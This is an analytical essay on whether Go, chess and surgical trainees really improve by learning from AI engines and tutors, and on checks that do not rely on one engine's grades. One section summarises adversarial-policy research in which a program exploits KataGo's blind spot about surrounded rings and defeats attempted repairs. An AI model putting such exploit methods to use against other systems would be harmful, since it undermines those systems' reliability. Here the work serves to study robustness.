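In the games that Choi and colleagues graded, the average opening move before the first strong public engine lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. The 30 per cent improvement they found therefore amounts to about 0.76 points a move. Each player makes fifteen of the first thirty moves, so someone who improved this much while everyone else stayed the same would have finished the opening with a winning chance roughly 11 points higher. Opponents were improving too, so most of that advantage cancelled out.

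The improvement built up slowly. Before the release, the marks rose by only 0.007 points a quarter. From the trend, Choi and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.22 points in the first quarter after the release, growing by about 0.12 points every quarter. One would expect people who are studying to improve at this pace, though a fashion can spread at the same speed.

No records show who trained with an engine or how much, so Choi and colleagues used age as a rough proxy. Players under 27 and older players followed similar trends before 2017, but the younger group then improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more. This gap probably understates the effect of training with engines, because many older players used them too.

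In the same comparison, younger players increased their share of moves matching the engine's first choice by 3.1 percentage points relative to older players. The relative increase was 2.5 points for moves among the engine's top three and 1.8 points for those among its top five. Choi and colleagues read this as a sign of real learning, because a student of an engine will concentrate on its best move. But moves ranked second to fifth became relatively less common, by 1.3 points, so on balance about two in five of the extra first choices replaced moves that the engine already ranked among its five best. These replacements count as improvement only if the engine is right about fine distinctions between good moves.

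The fall in errors is better evidence that the moves improved. An engine's evaluation has to be badly wrong to show a ten-point loss where there is none, but a small bias can put two good moves in the wrong order. Choi and colleagues' analysis attributes the rise in scores mainly to players making fewer errors and to their worst mistakes being smaller. If that is right, most of the rise is probably real.

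They also report that better marks, especially early in the game, correlated with winning. This ties the marks to a result the engine did not determine. But strong players tend to both open well and win, so the correlation could exist even if the engine's finer judgements about openings were poor.

The first chess computers, which reached Western European players from 1977 and Soviet players from 1989, were weaker than the best human players. Choi and colleagues describe work by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), which found that the gains from these computers went to players who had started out weaker and had few chances to train against people. In Go, players at every level improved, though the less skilled still gained most. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the new engines being stronger than any human player.

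### Moving towards the engines' style

A study from October 2026 uses KataGo to describe positions instead of marking moves. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point, run KataGo again, and record how the prediction shifts for each group of stones and each contested area. Repeating this with several random stones gives the strength of the link between any two of them:

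$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the shift in the prediction for group or area $i$, and the bar marks an average over the random stones. The distance between $i$ and $j$ is $d_{ij}$, and $L_0$ is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. The $E$ terms depend on how many empty points a group touches and how large an area is. The links form a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue is the position's *tension*. Tension is high when many parts of the board are linked, so that a move in one affects several others.

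Cerioli and colleagues found that tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its pre-2008 level. Recent professional games come close to those Leela Zero plays against itself.

Beginners' games have far more tension than experts' games, and tension falls steadily as amateurs climb the ranks. If professionals had only improved in the ordinary way, their games should have shown less tension, so the increase looks like a change of style. This study is therefore better evidence of convergence than a rise in engine scores, which could come from improvement alone.

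Imitation of engines doesn't easily explain some of the findings. The increase started eight years before AlphaGo, at about the time of early search programs such as Crazy Stone. Choi and colleagues point out that those programs played far worse than professionals, who therefore had little reason to copy them. The internet may be part of the explanation. Beheim found that openings had been changing faster and faster since it arrived. Some of the professionals' simple habits also became slightly less like the engines'. Professionals now play a little closer to the previous move and touch enemy stones more often, while the programs in computer tournaments do the opposite. However, those tournaments include some weak programs, and Leela Zero's habits are close to the human ones.

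Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo's ownership predictions with Leela Zero's in 50 positions, and most correlations were between 0.70 and 0.98. The tension measure is therefore unlikely to depend on quirks of KataGo alone. But the two programs work in similar ways, so they may share some errors.

The same paper shows that the choice of which positions to count can reverse a comparison made with the same engine. When Cerioli and colleagues counted every move that lost at least three points of territory as an error, the tournament programs made errors on 21 per cent of their moves and human professionals on 5 per cent. This gap exaggerates how badly the programs played, because a program that is far ahead will give up points to play safe, and one that is hopelessly behind will play on where a human would resign. In positions where both sides still had a real chance, the programs' error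 rate was 2.1 per cent and the professionals' 4.4 per cent. The researchers add that using KataGo as the standard may favour programs built like it.

### Fewer ways to play a corner

If professionals are taking their judgements from the same few programs, their games should also become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined *joseki*, the standard sequences played in the corners early in the game. They counted the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern and tracked these patterns through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of all those played in the years before public engines, and their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon reached 18.7 per cent.

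A broader measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, which equals the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same. It rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20, equivalent to a drop from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

Choi and colleagues argue that the new patterns are better because they leave the two sides more evenly balanced. They measured the balance by an engine's estimates, so this argument has the same weakness as the other engine scores. Their data on thinking time don't depend on the engine. Players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later, less predictable part of the game, which suggests that they prepare the patterns beforehand. This is compatible with the tests for memorisation, because players can memorise the corner patterns and still have better judgement once play moves beyond them.

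The strongest players converged most on the new patterns. The ten patterns most popular in 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. In the study of move quality, however, the less skilled players improved most. Top players may have had less room to improve, but the contrast shows that the players who play most like an engine don't always improve most, even when an engine scores their moves.

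Beheim's much longer record makes the change look smaller. It covers 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and concentrates on the first two moves, one by each player. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The main families of openings are the same ones players established during the twentieth century. Variety in the first two moves was lowest in 2012 and rose moderately when the engines arrived. Beheim compares this with the 1930s, when young professionals transformed the opening, and finds the effect of AI modest.

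The two results are compatible because they describe different stages of the game. Professionals still play the first two moves, which usually take two corners of the empty board, much as they did before, but their next moves in each corner have changed a great deal. Beheim's own analysis of the first seven moves supports this. After one of the most common pairs of opening moves, the number of popular continuations grew in the internet era, then shrank once engines arrived.

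Professionals have also converged on a teacher's opinion without engines. Beheim recounts that in 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a particular opening. The move had been growing in popularity, and its respectable record of wins gave players no clear reason to drop it, yet it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. Go Seigen may well have been right, but players dropped the move because of his authority.

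### How often players match the engine

A simpler sign of convergence is the share of a player's moves that match the engine's choice. Shin and colleagues note that Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners used this kind of measure in a 2020 study of chess players' performance over the life cycle. It measures only agreement with the engine, so it can't separate convergence from improvement.

Match rates are also easy to misread without a baseline. Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's more than 37 per cent of the time, but that rate is unremarkable by itself and needn't reflect heavy imitation. In the 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, professionals matched KataGo on about 40 per cent of their first sixty moves over the whole period since 1950, most of which came before strong engines existed. The two figures cover different stages of the game and may rest on different settings, so they don't show that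 Shin Jin-seo matches engines less than his predecessors did. Evidence of convergence has to come from a change over time, such as the rise in first choices that Choi and colleagues found.

Agreement between engines and human play from before 2016 is in one respect more informative than agreement with human play today. Beheim notes that later Go engines, which learned without any human games, arrived at many of the openings that people already preferred. People and engines found these openings independently, so their agreement is evidence that the openings are good.

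## Checks in Go and chess that do not depend on one engine's opinion

Researchers can check an engine's grades against solved positions, game results, matches with a fixed opponent, or another engine. Solved positions are the most independent check because they involve no judgement, and a second engine is the least independent. More independent checks tend to cover less of the game. Solved positions all occur near the end, whereas any engine can grade an opening.

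### Endings with a known answer

A chess *endgame tablebase* lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build one by working backwards from every possible checkmate. They find the positions in which the player to move can deliver checkmate, then the positions in which the other player can't avoid reaching one of those, and so on until the list stops growing. Any position left over is a draw. The tables cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. They contain no estimates, so a player who has picked up an engine's mistakes gets no credit for repeating those mistakes.

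Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), used tablebases to study when people go wrong. They took millions of games, mostly from a free chess server, and looked at positions with six pieces or fewer. A move counted as a blunder if it worsened the result under perfect play, for instance from a win to a draw. They measured the difficulty of a position by its *blunder potential*:

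$$\beta = \frac{\text{legal moves that are blunders}}{\text{all legal moves}}$$

A position's blunder potential is the probability that a randomly chosen legal move is a blunder. If 15 of a player's 20 legal moves throw away a win, the blunder potential is 0.75. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

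The study did not test whether people had learned from engines, but its method could test this for endgames. Researchers would compare players who had trained with an engine with players who hadn't, using positions of equal blunder potential because better players may reach harder endgames. They could also measure the engine's own error rate on those positions by running it without access to the tables.

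A tablebase is always right about whether a move keeps a draw, but it doesn't measure how hard the move is for a person to answer. Two moves that both keep a draw get the same rating, even if one wins more games between people because it sets a problem that most opponents would fail to solve, while the other is easy to answer.

Nobody can build such a table for full-size Go, which has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions. Researchers have solved Go on a 5-by-5 board. On the full board, they can solve some local fights and very late endings, when the unsettled area has split into small regions that no longer affect each other. Shin and colleagues found almost all of the professionals' improvement in the first 50 moves, when most of the board is still empty. An exact check of late endings would be sound, but it would test a part of the game where engines seem to have taught players little.

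### Trained players against untrained ones

Players win or lose under the rules of the game, so agreeing with an engine does not in itself improve their results. Game results can therefore show a gain from engines while only some players have access to one, but not a gain that everybody shares. If two groups start out equally strong and the one with engines improves by 50 rating points relative to the other, its members should score 57 per cent in games between the groups. It takes about 400 games to distinguish that score from an even contest.

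The gap closes again once the second group gets engines too, even though nobody has become worse. It may close sooner if the untrained players copy openings from the opponents who beat them. But a new move may win games for a while only because opponents haven't seen it before, so early results could overstate the benefit of engine training. Researchers would need to check whether the advantage lasts once the moves are familiar.

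Gaessler and Piezunka's study of the first chess computers relied on staggered access of this kind between Western Europe and the Soviet Union. The computers were an imperfect substitute for scarce human training partners. People who trained with them did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers did not make them. An engine that scores each move assuming the best possible reply would add little for this skill, so its scores could easily fail to show that players lacked it.

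Access to a computer is only a rough measure of training with one. Riedl and Bogert (2024) point out in *Who Benefits from AI?* that Gaessler and Piezunka did not directly observe who used the computers. The late arrival of computers in the Soviet Union also coincided with political upheaval, which changed players' lives in other ways.

Go records could support a similar test. The extra improvement that Choi and colleagues found among players under 27 adds up to three or four percentage points of win probability over a player's 15 opening moves. If Leela Zero's estimates hold for human play, younger players should have won three or four more of every 100 games against older ones than they did before. Detecting a change of 3.5 points takes roughly 3,200 games between the age groups in each period. The sample of nearly 25,000 games may be large enough, but young players tend to overtake older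 ones anyway, so researchers would have to allow for the trend before 2017.

### Chess players who asked for feedback

Riedl and Bogert tracked individual players' use of an engine on Lichess, a free chess site where players can have Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, analyze a finished game. The analysis shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. The site records which games received this feedback but not who requested it, so they used games against bots, where the human almost certainly requested it. Their data cover 52,251 people, with up to 50 games each.

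They measured skill by the accuracy of every move rather than by game results. They scored the moves with Stockfish 16, at the same search setting as the site's feedback feature, so the engine that people learned from was also used to measure their skill. They repeated the analysis on games against human opponents, which tests whether people can use what they learned against a different kind of player, but they scored those games with Stockfish too.

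The data would have allowed a more independent measure. Riedl and Bogert note that most of the bots keep the same underlying strength until somebody updates them, which rarely happens. If a player's results against an unchanged bot improved, that would mean the player had become stronger against that opponent, however Stockfish rated the moves. Riedl and Bogert recorded who won each game, but used losses mainly to study when people seek feedback.

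Players asked for feedback on about 21 per cent of their wins and 11 per cent of their losses. Keen players may both ask more often and improve faster, so in a simple comparison the results of their effort would look like an effect of the engine. Riedl and Bogert first compared each player's games with that player's own earlier ones. Later accuracy was 0.05 points higher on a scale of 100 for each loss a player had analysed, and 0.05 points lower for each win. Overall, feedback made no difference.

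Those comparisons can still be misleading if a player's motivation changes over time. To correct for this, Riedl and Bogert used influences on feedback use that should not affect improvement in any other way, such as whether the player had discovered the feature yet and how many games other people analysed that day, which falls when the servers have trouble. After the correction, the estimated effects of feedback on wins, on losses and overall were all zero after rounding. They conclude that motivated players would have learned as much without the engine.

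That conclusion is stronger than the correction can support. A player counts as having discovered the feature after using it once, and keen players probably do that sooner. The correction also includes a term for unexpected losses, with an estimated effect of −5.17 accuracy points. Accuracy in the data is ordinarily about 5 points lower in lost games than in won games, so the term seems to control for whether the player lost the game being scored. If so, the estimate would miss part of what players learn, because players who become more accurate lose less often.

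The finding that feedback made no difference on average doesn't depend on the correction, though. Stockfish both provided the feedback and measured its effect, but this is more likely to create a false gain than to hide a real one, so the finding is still some evidence. The study can't rule out slow learning, since players took an average of 53 days to play their 50 games.

Its evidence on convergence does not rely on engine marks. Riedl and Bogert sorted Lichess games by their standard opening codes and calculated how varied the openings were each day. They then compared the 15 days before and after each of 42 major updates to the site, 24 of which concerned the analysis feature. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after those 24 updates and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. With 30-day windows, the fall was 0.27.

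The first of these estimates is barely statistically significant. Riedl and Bogert counted an update as related to the feature if its release notes contained the word "analysis". The analysis page on Lichess also offers statistics from human games, so some of the convergence may have come from copying people. They acknowledge that players may be converging on better openings, but doubt this is the whole explanation because the loss of variety is concentrated among players who used the feedback. That argument is weak because those players are also the most likely to have found the better openings.

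### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A fixed engine can provide an absolute measure of strength, because the same program with the same settings plays equally well every year. The engine must give a handicap, or it would win every game. The handicap at which a player wins half the time measures that player's strength, and can be used to detect improvement even when the whole profession improves together.

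Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a three-game series in Seoul in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap in every game. He resigned the first game on 17 July (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*) and won the second by 4.5 points two days later (천). He won the deciding game by 11.5 points on 21 July. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) gives the series score as 2–1.

Shin had other advantages besides the handicap. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he had five hours for each game plus 30-second periods after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The newspaper's account of the first game, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), reports that KataGo ran on four graphics cards. Repeating the test in 2031 would require the same version of KataGo, computing power and time limits.

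Three games are very little evidence of a player's strength. Shin won two of the three, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 99 per cent for his chance of winning a game. The result also can't show that he, or anybody else, has improved since engines arrived, because no earlier match was played under the same conditions. It shows that the best human player can sometimes beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

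It also shows how far an engine's percentages can be from a human's real chances. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, citing the Yonhap news agency, put Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 per cent. If that had been his real chance in every game, he would have had about a 3 per cent chance of losing at least one of the three games, and he lost the first.

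A match against the engine that taught the player has another weakness as a check. The rules decide the result, but an opponent can exploit only the mistakes it can detect. If Shin has learned from KataGo to overvalue a certain corner exchange, KataGo overvalues it too and may never exploit it. Shin is said to train with AI for more than ten hours a day, and his moves match its suggestions well above the average rate of 28.5 per cent, according to 羊城晚报. His opponent in July was therefore unusually unlikely to expose any mistakes he had learned from it.

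Long training with an engine can also teach someone how to beat that engine. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes Shin's win to avoiding fights and concentrating on securing territory. In the second game, he chose a long corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. These were sensible ways to protect a lead against a stronger opponent, but they may be of little use in an even game against another professional. Shin also said after the first game that KataGo's unexpected opening had made everything he had prepared useless.

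A better test would use many players and adjust the handicap by points of compensation, which allow smaller steps than whole stones, until each player wins about half of the games. If professionals needed 17 points against a fixed version of KataGo in 2026 and 12 in 2031, they would have become five points stronger against that opponent. Including players who train with different engines, or with none, would help separate general improvement from practice against KataGo.

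Older programs offer a way to compare today's professionals with earlier ones. In 2013, the program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Yoshio Ishida after starting with four extra stones. If the same version still runs on comparable hardware, today's professionals could play it under the same conditions. They could not have learned Crazy Stone's mistakes by studying KataGo. But the comparison would rest on very few games from before 2016, played by professionals who had little experience against programs.

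### Why engines agree

The easiest check is to have another engine grade the same games, because it requires no new players or matches. However, the leading Go engines have much in common. Leela Zero and KataGo both search ahead, judge positions with a neural network, and learn from games against themselves.

An engine that learns by self-play gets a lot of practice with the positions it tends to reach and little with positions that neither side steers towards. Another engine that tends to play similar moves will have little practice with many of the same positions. If both rate such a position as safe, the second rating adds little evidence, because neither engine has had much chance to discover otherwise. Agreement is stronger evidence in common openings, which engines have played out millions of times.

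Letting an engine search for longer helps when the flaw in a move appears within the moves it examines. But the search has to stop somewhere, and the same network still evaluates the positions where it stops and guides which moves to explore. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, a longer search may explore other moves instead of the ones that would expose the mistake.

Chess researchers can choose evaluators that differ more from each other than Go researchers can. Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned, whereas Leela Chess Zero learned by self-play. A gain that appears under both an old version of Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero is less likely to come from a shared error than one that appears under two self-play engines. Go has no equally strong engine of the older type. A weaker one would be enough if it picked the better move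 more often than chance, but programs from before 2016 might not do so when choosing between two good professional openings.

### Groups that only look safe

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that strong engines can share a serious error. Their program, trained only to beat KataGo, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

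The attacking program had practised only against KataGo, but it also beat two other self-play engines, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in a few per cent of games. That rate understates how widely engines shared the weakness, because the program couldn't adjust to its new opponents. A strong amateur on the team learned the method and used it to beat top engines without a computer's help. Longer search didn't remove the weakness either, as the attacking program still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move.

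These games are independent ground truth in a very plain form. KataGo estimated that it was nearly certain to win, and then it lost.

Tseng and colleagues later tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One added positions with surrounded rings to KataGo's training, another trained the engine repeatedly against new attackers, and the third replaced the usual type of neural network with a different one. Some of the repaired engines resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the same trick. The failure of the new type of network is especially relevant to second opinions, because two engines can differ in design and still share a blind spot if both learned by self-play.

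### How much this matters in the opening

A ring of the dangerous kind takes many moves to build and rarely appears unless a player is trying to create one. Professional openings contain nothing like it. Suppose that one opening in a thousand later leads to such a ring, and that the engine's estimate is then wrong by the full 100 percentage points. The average error in its estimates of opening positions would be at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with the improvement of about 0.76 points a move that Choi and colleagues found. The error would affect that figure only if it favoured the new moves over the old ones, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

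So the known blunders are not a good reason to dismiss the professionals' higher marks. For openings, a more realistic worry is that the engine has a small bias towards certain moves, which recurs in game after game. Attackers have little reason to look for such a small bias, because it would rarely decide a game against a far stronger engine.

However, the bias would have to be large to explain the whole improvement. If it did, professionals who adopted the engine's openings before their rivals would have gained nothing in actual games, whereas Leela Zero's estimates imply about 11 extra wins in every hundred. A difference that large should be visible in early adopters' results against everyone else, if researchers can identify them.

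## Teaching experiments in which the AI teacher supplies the answers

Go professionals chose what to study with an engine, and nobody recorded what they studied. In a teaching experiment, researchers choose what each person sees and when to test them, so they can link changes in people's answers to the lessons much more closely. But the AI that teaches often provides the answer key too, so any error the pupils learn from it counts as correct.

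### Looking for ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

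They define a *concept* as a unit of knowledge that motivates a plan, and they represent it as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for a given position. AlphaZero picks its moves by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it had explored and rejected, and looked for a direction in which the preferred line scores higher at every step:

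$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $v$ is the concept, $z_t^{+}$ is the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is those of a rejected one. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Minimising the total size of the entries in $v$ pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

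The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so AlphaZero's choice of move in these positions changed late in its training.

### Two filters

Most of the directions that this search produces are useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

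For comparison, the researchers trained the same pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. But the pupil that had studied a concept also did better on random positions, so some of its advantage may have come from richer examples in general rather than from the concept itself.

The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations for grandmaster games and for AlphaZero's games, and checked which set could better reconstruct each concept. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

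Both filters measure concepts against AlphaZero. A concept counts as teachable if the pupil comes to agree with AlphaZero, and as novel if AlphaZero's network represents it better through its own games than through human ones. An idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to play could therefore pass the novelty test. The players described moves as "something new" and "not natural", which is some reassurance that the concepts were new to them.

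### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without written or spoken explanations or concept labels. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
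|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. Altogether, the players improved from 25 to 47 per cent.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the total gain is 11 puzzles, any results with that pattern have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain may still be statistically significant, but the evidence is considerably weaker than the published standard error implies.

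No grandmaster took both tests without the lesson in between, so there is nothing to compare the gain with. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The players may also have learned, from a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, to look for unnatural ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that players of this standard look for hidden ideas all the time and so should be harder to influence. That is plausible, but the first player found none of the twelve moves, which is surprising if that player was already looking for moves of this kind.

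Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so even with so few players, the researchers could have included a control by also testing each player on another's concepts. If scores had risen as much on those as on the concepts the player had studied, the lessons would have taught a general habit rather than the particular ideas.

### Was AlphaZero right?

The scores depend entirely on AlphaZero's choices. A blunder gets the same score as a move that is almost as good as AlphaZero's, and the main article reports no marking by a second engine.

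The paper works through some of the puzzles in detail. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight. Black can drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn, and it then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White because the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, whereas without the pawn move White would be losing. Readers can play through this line themselves rather than rely on AlphaZero for every step, though the verdict on the final position is still a judgement.

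The grandmasters in the same example may already have known the concept, since provoking a weakness is certainly a familiar idea. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later. If calculation was the obstacle, the grandmasters needed to search further, and a lesson in concepts would not have helped much.

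AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games, which is evidence independent of its own evaluation of moves. If its move was wrong in 5 per cent of the puzzles, players learning its errors could account for at most 5 of the 22 percentage points gained, even if they chose none of those wrong moves before the lesson and all of them afterwards. Its error rate may be higher in these puzzles than in ordinary positions, because the researchers picked positions on which different versions of it disagreed. Still, the lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than AlphaZero's mistakes.

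Agreement with AlphaZero is also the right measure for the paper's main claim, that knowledge can pass from the network to a person. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say the grandmasters improved at finding moves "aligned with AZ's choices". If neither practice nor the test itself produced the gain, they have shown that transfer is possible at the very top of human chess. Only games against other people could show whether the grandmasters also became stronger players.

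### Surgery students and their AI coach

In surgery, human experts can grade the same performance that the algorithm grades. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 70 medical students into three groups. In virtual reality, each student removed a brain tumour five times using a suction tool and forceps, then performed a longer, more realistic operation. Between practice attempts, one group received feedback from an AI coach, another received it from a senior trainee neurosurgeon who watched remotely, and the third received none.

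The coach, the Virtual Operative Assistant, taught four measurements that distinguish experts from novices: the rate of bleeding, the greatest force applied with the forceps, the forceps' acceleration, and the distance between the tips of the two instruments. A different algorithm from the same laboratory, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), scored the students. Five times a second, it used 16 measurements to rate the student from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). These included the four the coach taught, so the score partly tested what one group had practised.

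Experts who did not know which group each student belonged to also rated videos of the realistic operation from 1 to 7 on the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), a standard scale for surgical technique. The table compares the two sets of marks for that operation, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

| Comparison | Difference in ICEMS score | Difference in experts' rating |
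|---|---|---|
| AI-coached minus taught by a person | +0.53 (0.40 to 0.67) | +0.23 (−0.59 to 1.06) |
| AI-coached minus no feedback | +0.49 (0.34 to 0.61) | +0.78 (−0.06 to 1.61) |
| Taught by a person minus no feedback | −0.04 | +0.54 |

The two scales have different units, but the confidence intervals allow a rough conversion to standard deviations. The AI-coached students were more than two standard deviations ahead of those taught by a person on the algorithm's score, but only about 0.2 ahead on the experts' ratings, a lead that could easily be chance. Human ratings are noisier, and this shrinks any difference measured in standard deviations, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two results.

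The experts' ratings suited the human instructors, who had set out to teach all six categories on the rating scale, just as the algorithm's ratings suited the AI teacher. Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that either measure alone could favour one of the groups. They also report that the algorithm did not detect improvements that experts saw in the students taught by a person.

The comparison with the untaught group avoids part of this problem, because the AI coach did not teach from the experts' scale. The experts rated the AI-coached students about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the untaught students. The confidence interval just includes zero, but the advantage was clear in two of the six categories, respect for tissue and economy of movement. The AI coach probably taught the students something that surgeons value, though much less than the related algorithm's score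 suggests.

### Safer and slower

In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (2023), Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues returned to the recordings of the AI-coached and untaught students to see what else had changed. They examined 180 measurements and compared the students with 14 practising neurosurgeons. On 52 measurements, the AI-coached students changed significantly between the first and fifth attempts and the untaught students did not. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about nine significant results in 180, so some of the 52 are probably spurious, but most can't be.

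Some of the changes were improvements. By the fifth attempt, the AI-coached students removed much less healthy tissue than the untaught students, and the amount was within the surgeons' range. They also kept their instruments closer together and varied the force on the forceps less.

But the coaching also made the students slower, which took them further from the surgeons on two measures. The AI coach had told them to limit the acceleration of the hand holding the forceps, and their other hand slowed down too. That other hand moved about 6.5 millimetres a second slower than in the untaught group, a large difference given that the surgeons averaged 13.5. The coached students also removed tumour more slowly than the untaught group, by about a third of the surgeons' rate.

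None of the coach's four lessons rewarded removing the tumour. When it corrected force and acceleration, it also mostly asked for less, and a student who hears that after every attempt may well become too cautious. A score based only on the taught measurements would show a clear success, because the losses were in things that nobody had taught or tested.

The experts' ratings did not show the loss either. The experts rated the AI-coached students above the untaught ones on economy of movement. They may have been right, since slow movements can still be economical, but the ratings alone would not show that the students were removing less tumour per minute. The simulator's records of the volume of tumour removed and the damage to healthy tissue are more useful here, because they measure the results of the simulated operation and don't require an algorithm or expert to judge how skilful the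 student looked.

### When one system coaches and scores

In the laboratory's next trial, one system, ICEMS, both taught students and measured their performance. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups and analysed 97 students in total. In the first group, ICEMS spoke to students during the operation whenever their technique departed from an expert's, and afterwards showed them video clips of their errors. The second group learned from a human instructor in the room, and the third saw only their own results on the same measurements after each attempt.

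By the fifth practice attempt, ICEMS scored the students it coached 0.33 points higher than those with a human instructor. That lead nearly disappeared in the realistic operation, where the two groups averaged −0.23 and −0.26. The group that saw only its results averaged −0.34, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Because the high ICEMS scores mostly didn't carry over to the new operation, the students may have learned to do well on one particular exercise rather than to score well with ICEMS in general. The realistic operation was also harder, and Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that a larger sample or more practice might have revealed a difference.

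Experts who didn't know which group each student was in gave the ICEMS-coached students 4.30 out of 7 for that operation, compared with 4.11 for those taught in person and 3.47 for those who saw only their results. Only the difference between the ICEMS-coached students and those who saw only their results was significant. The experts' ratings therefore showed a benefit of coaching over results alone that the system's own score did not clearly show. We would expect the opposite if the system's score were biased towards the students it coached. However, the students who saw only their results had practised for the same measurements, which would have narrowed the gap in the system's score.

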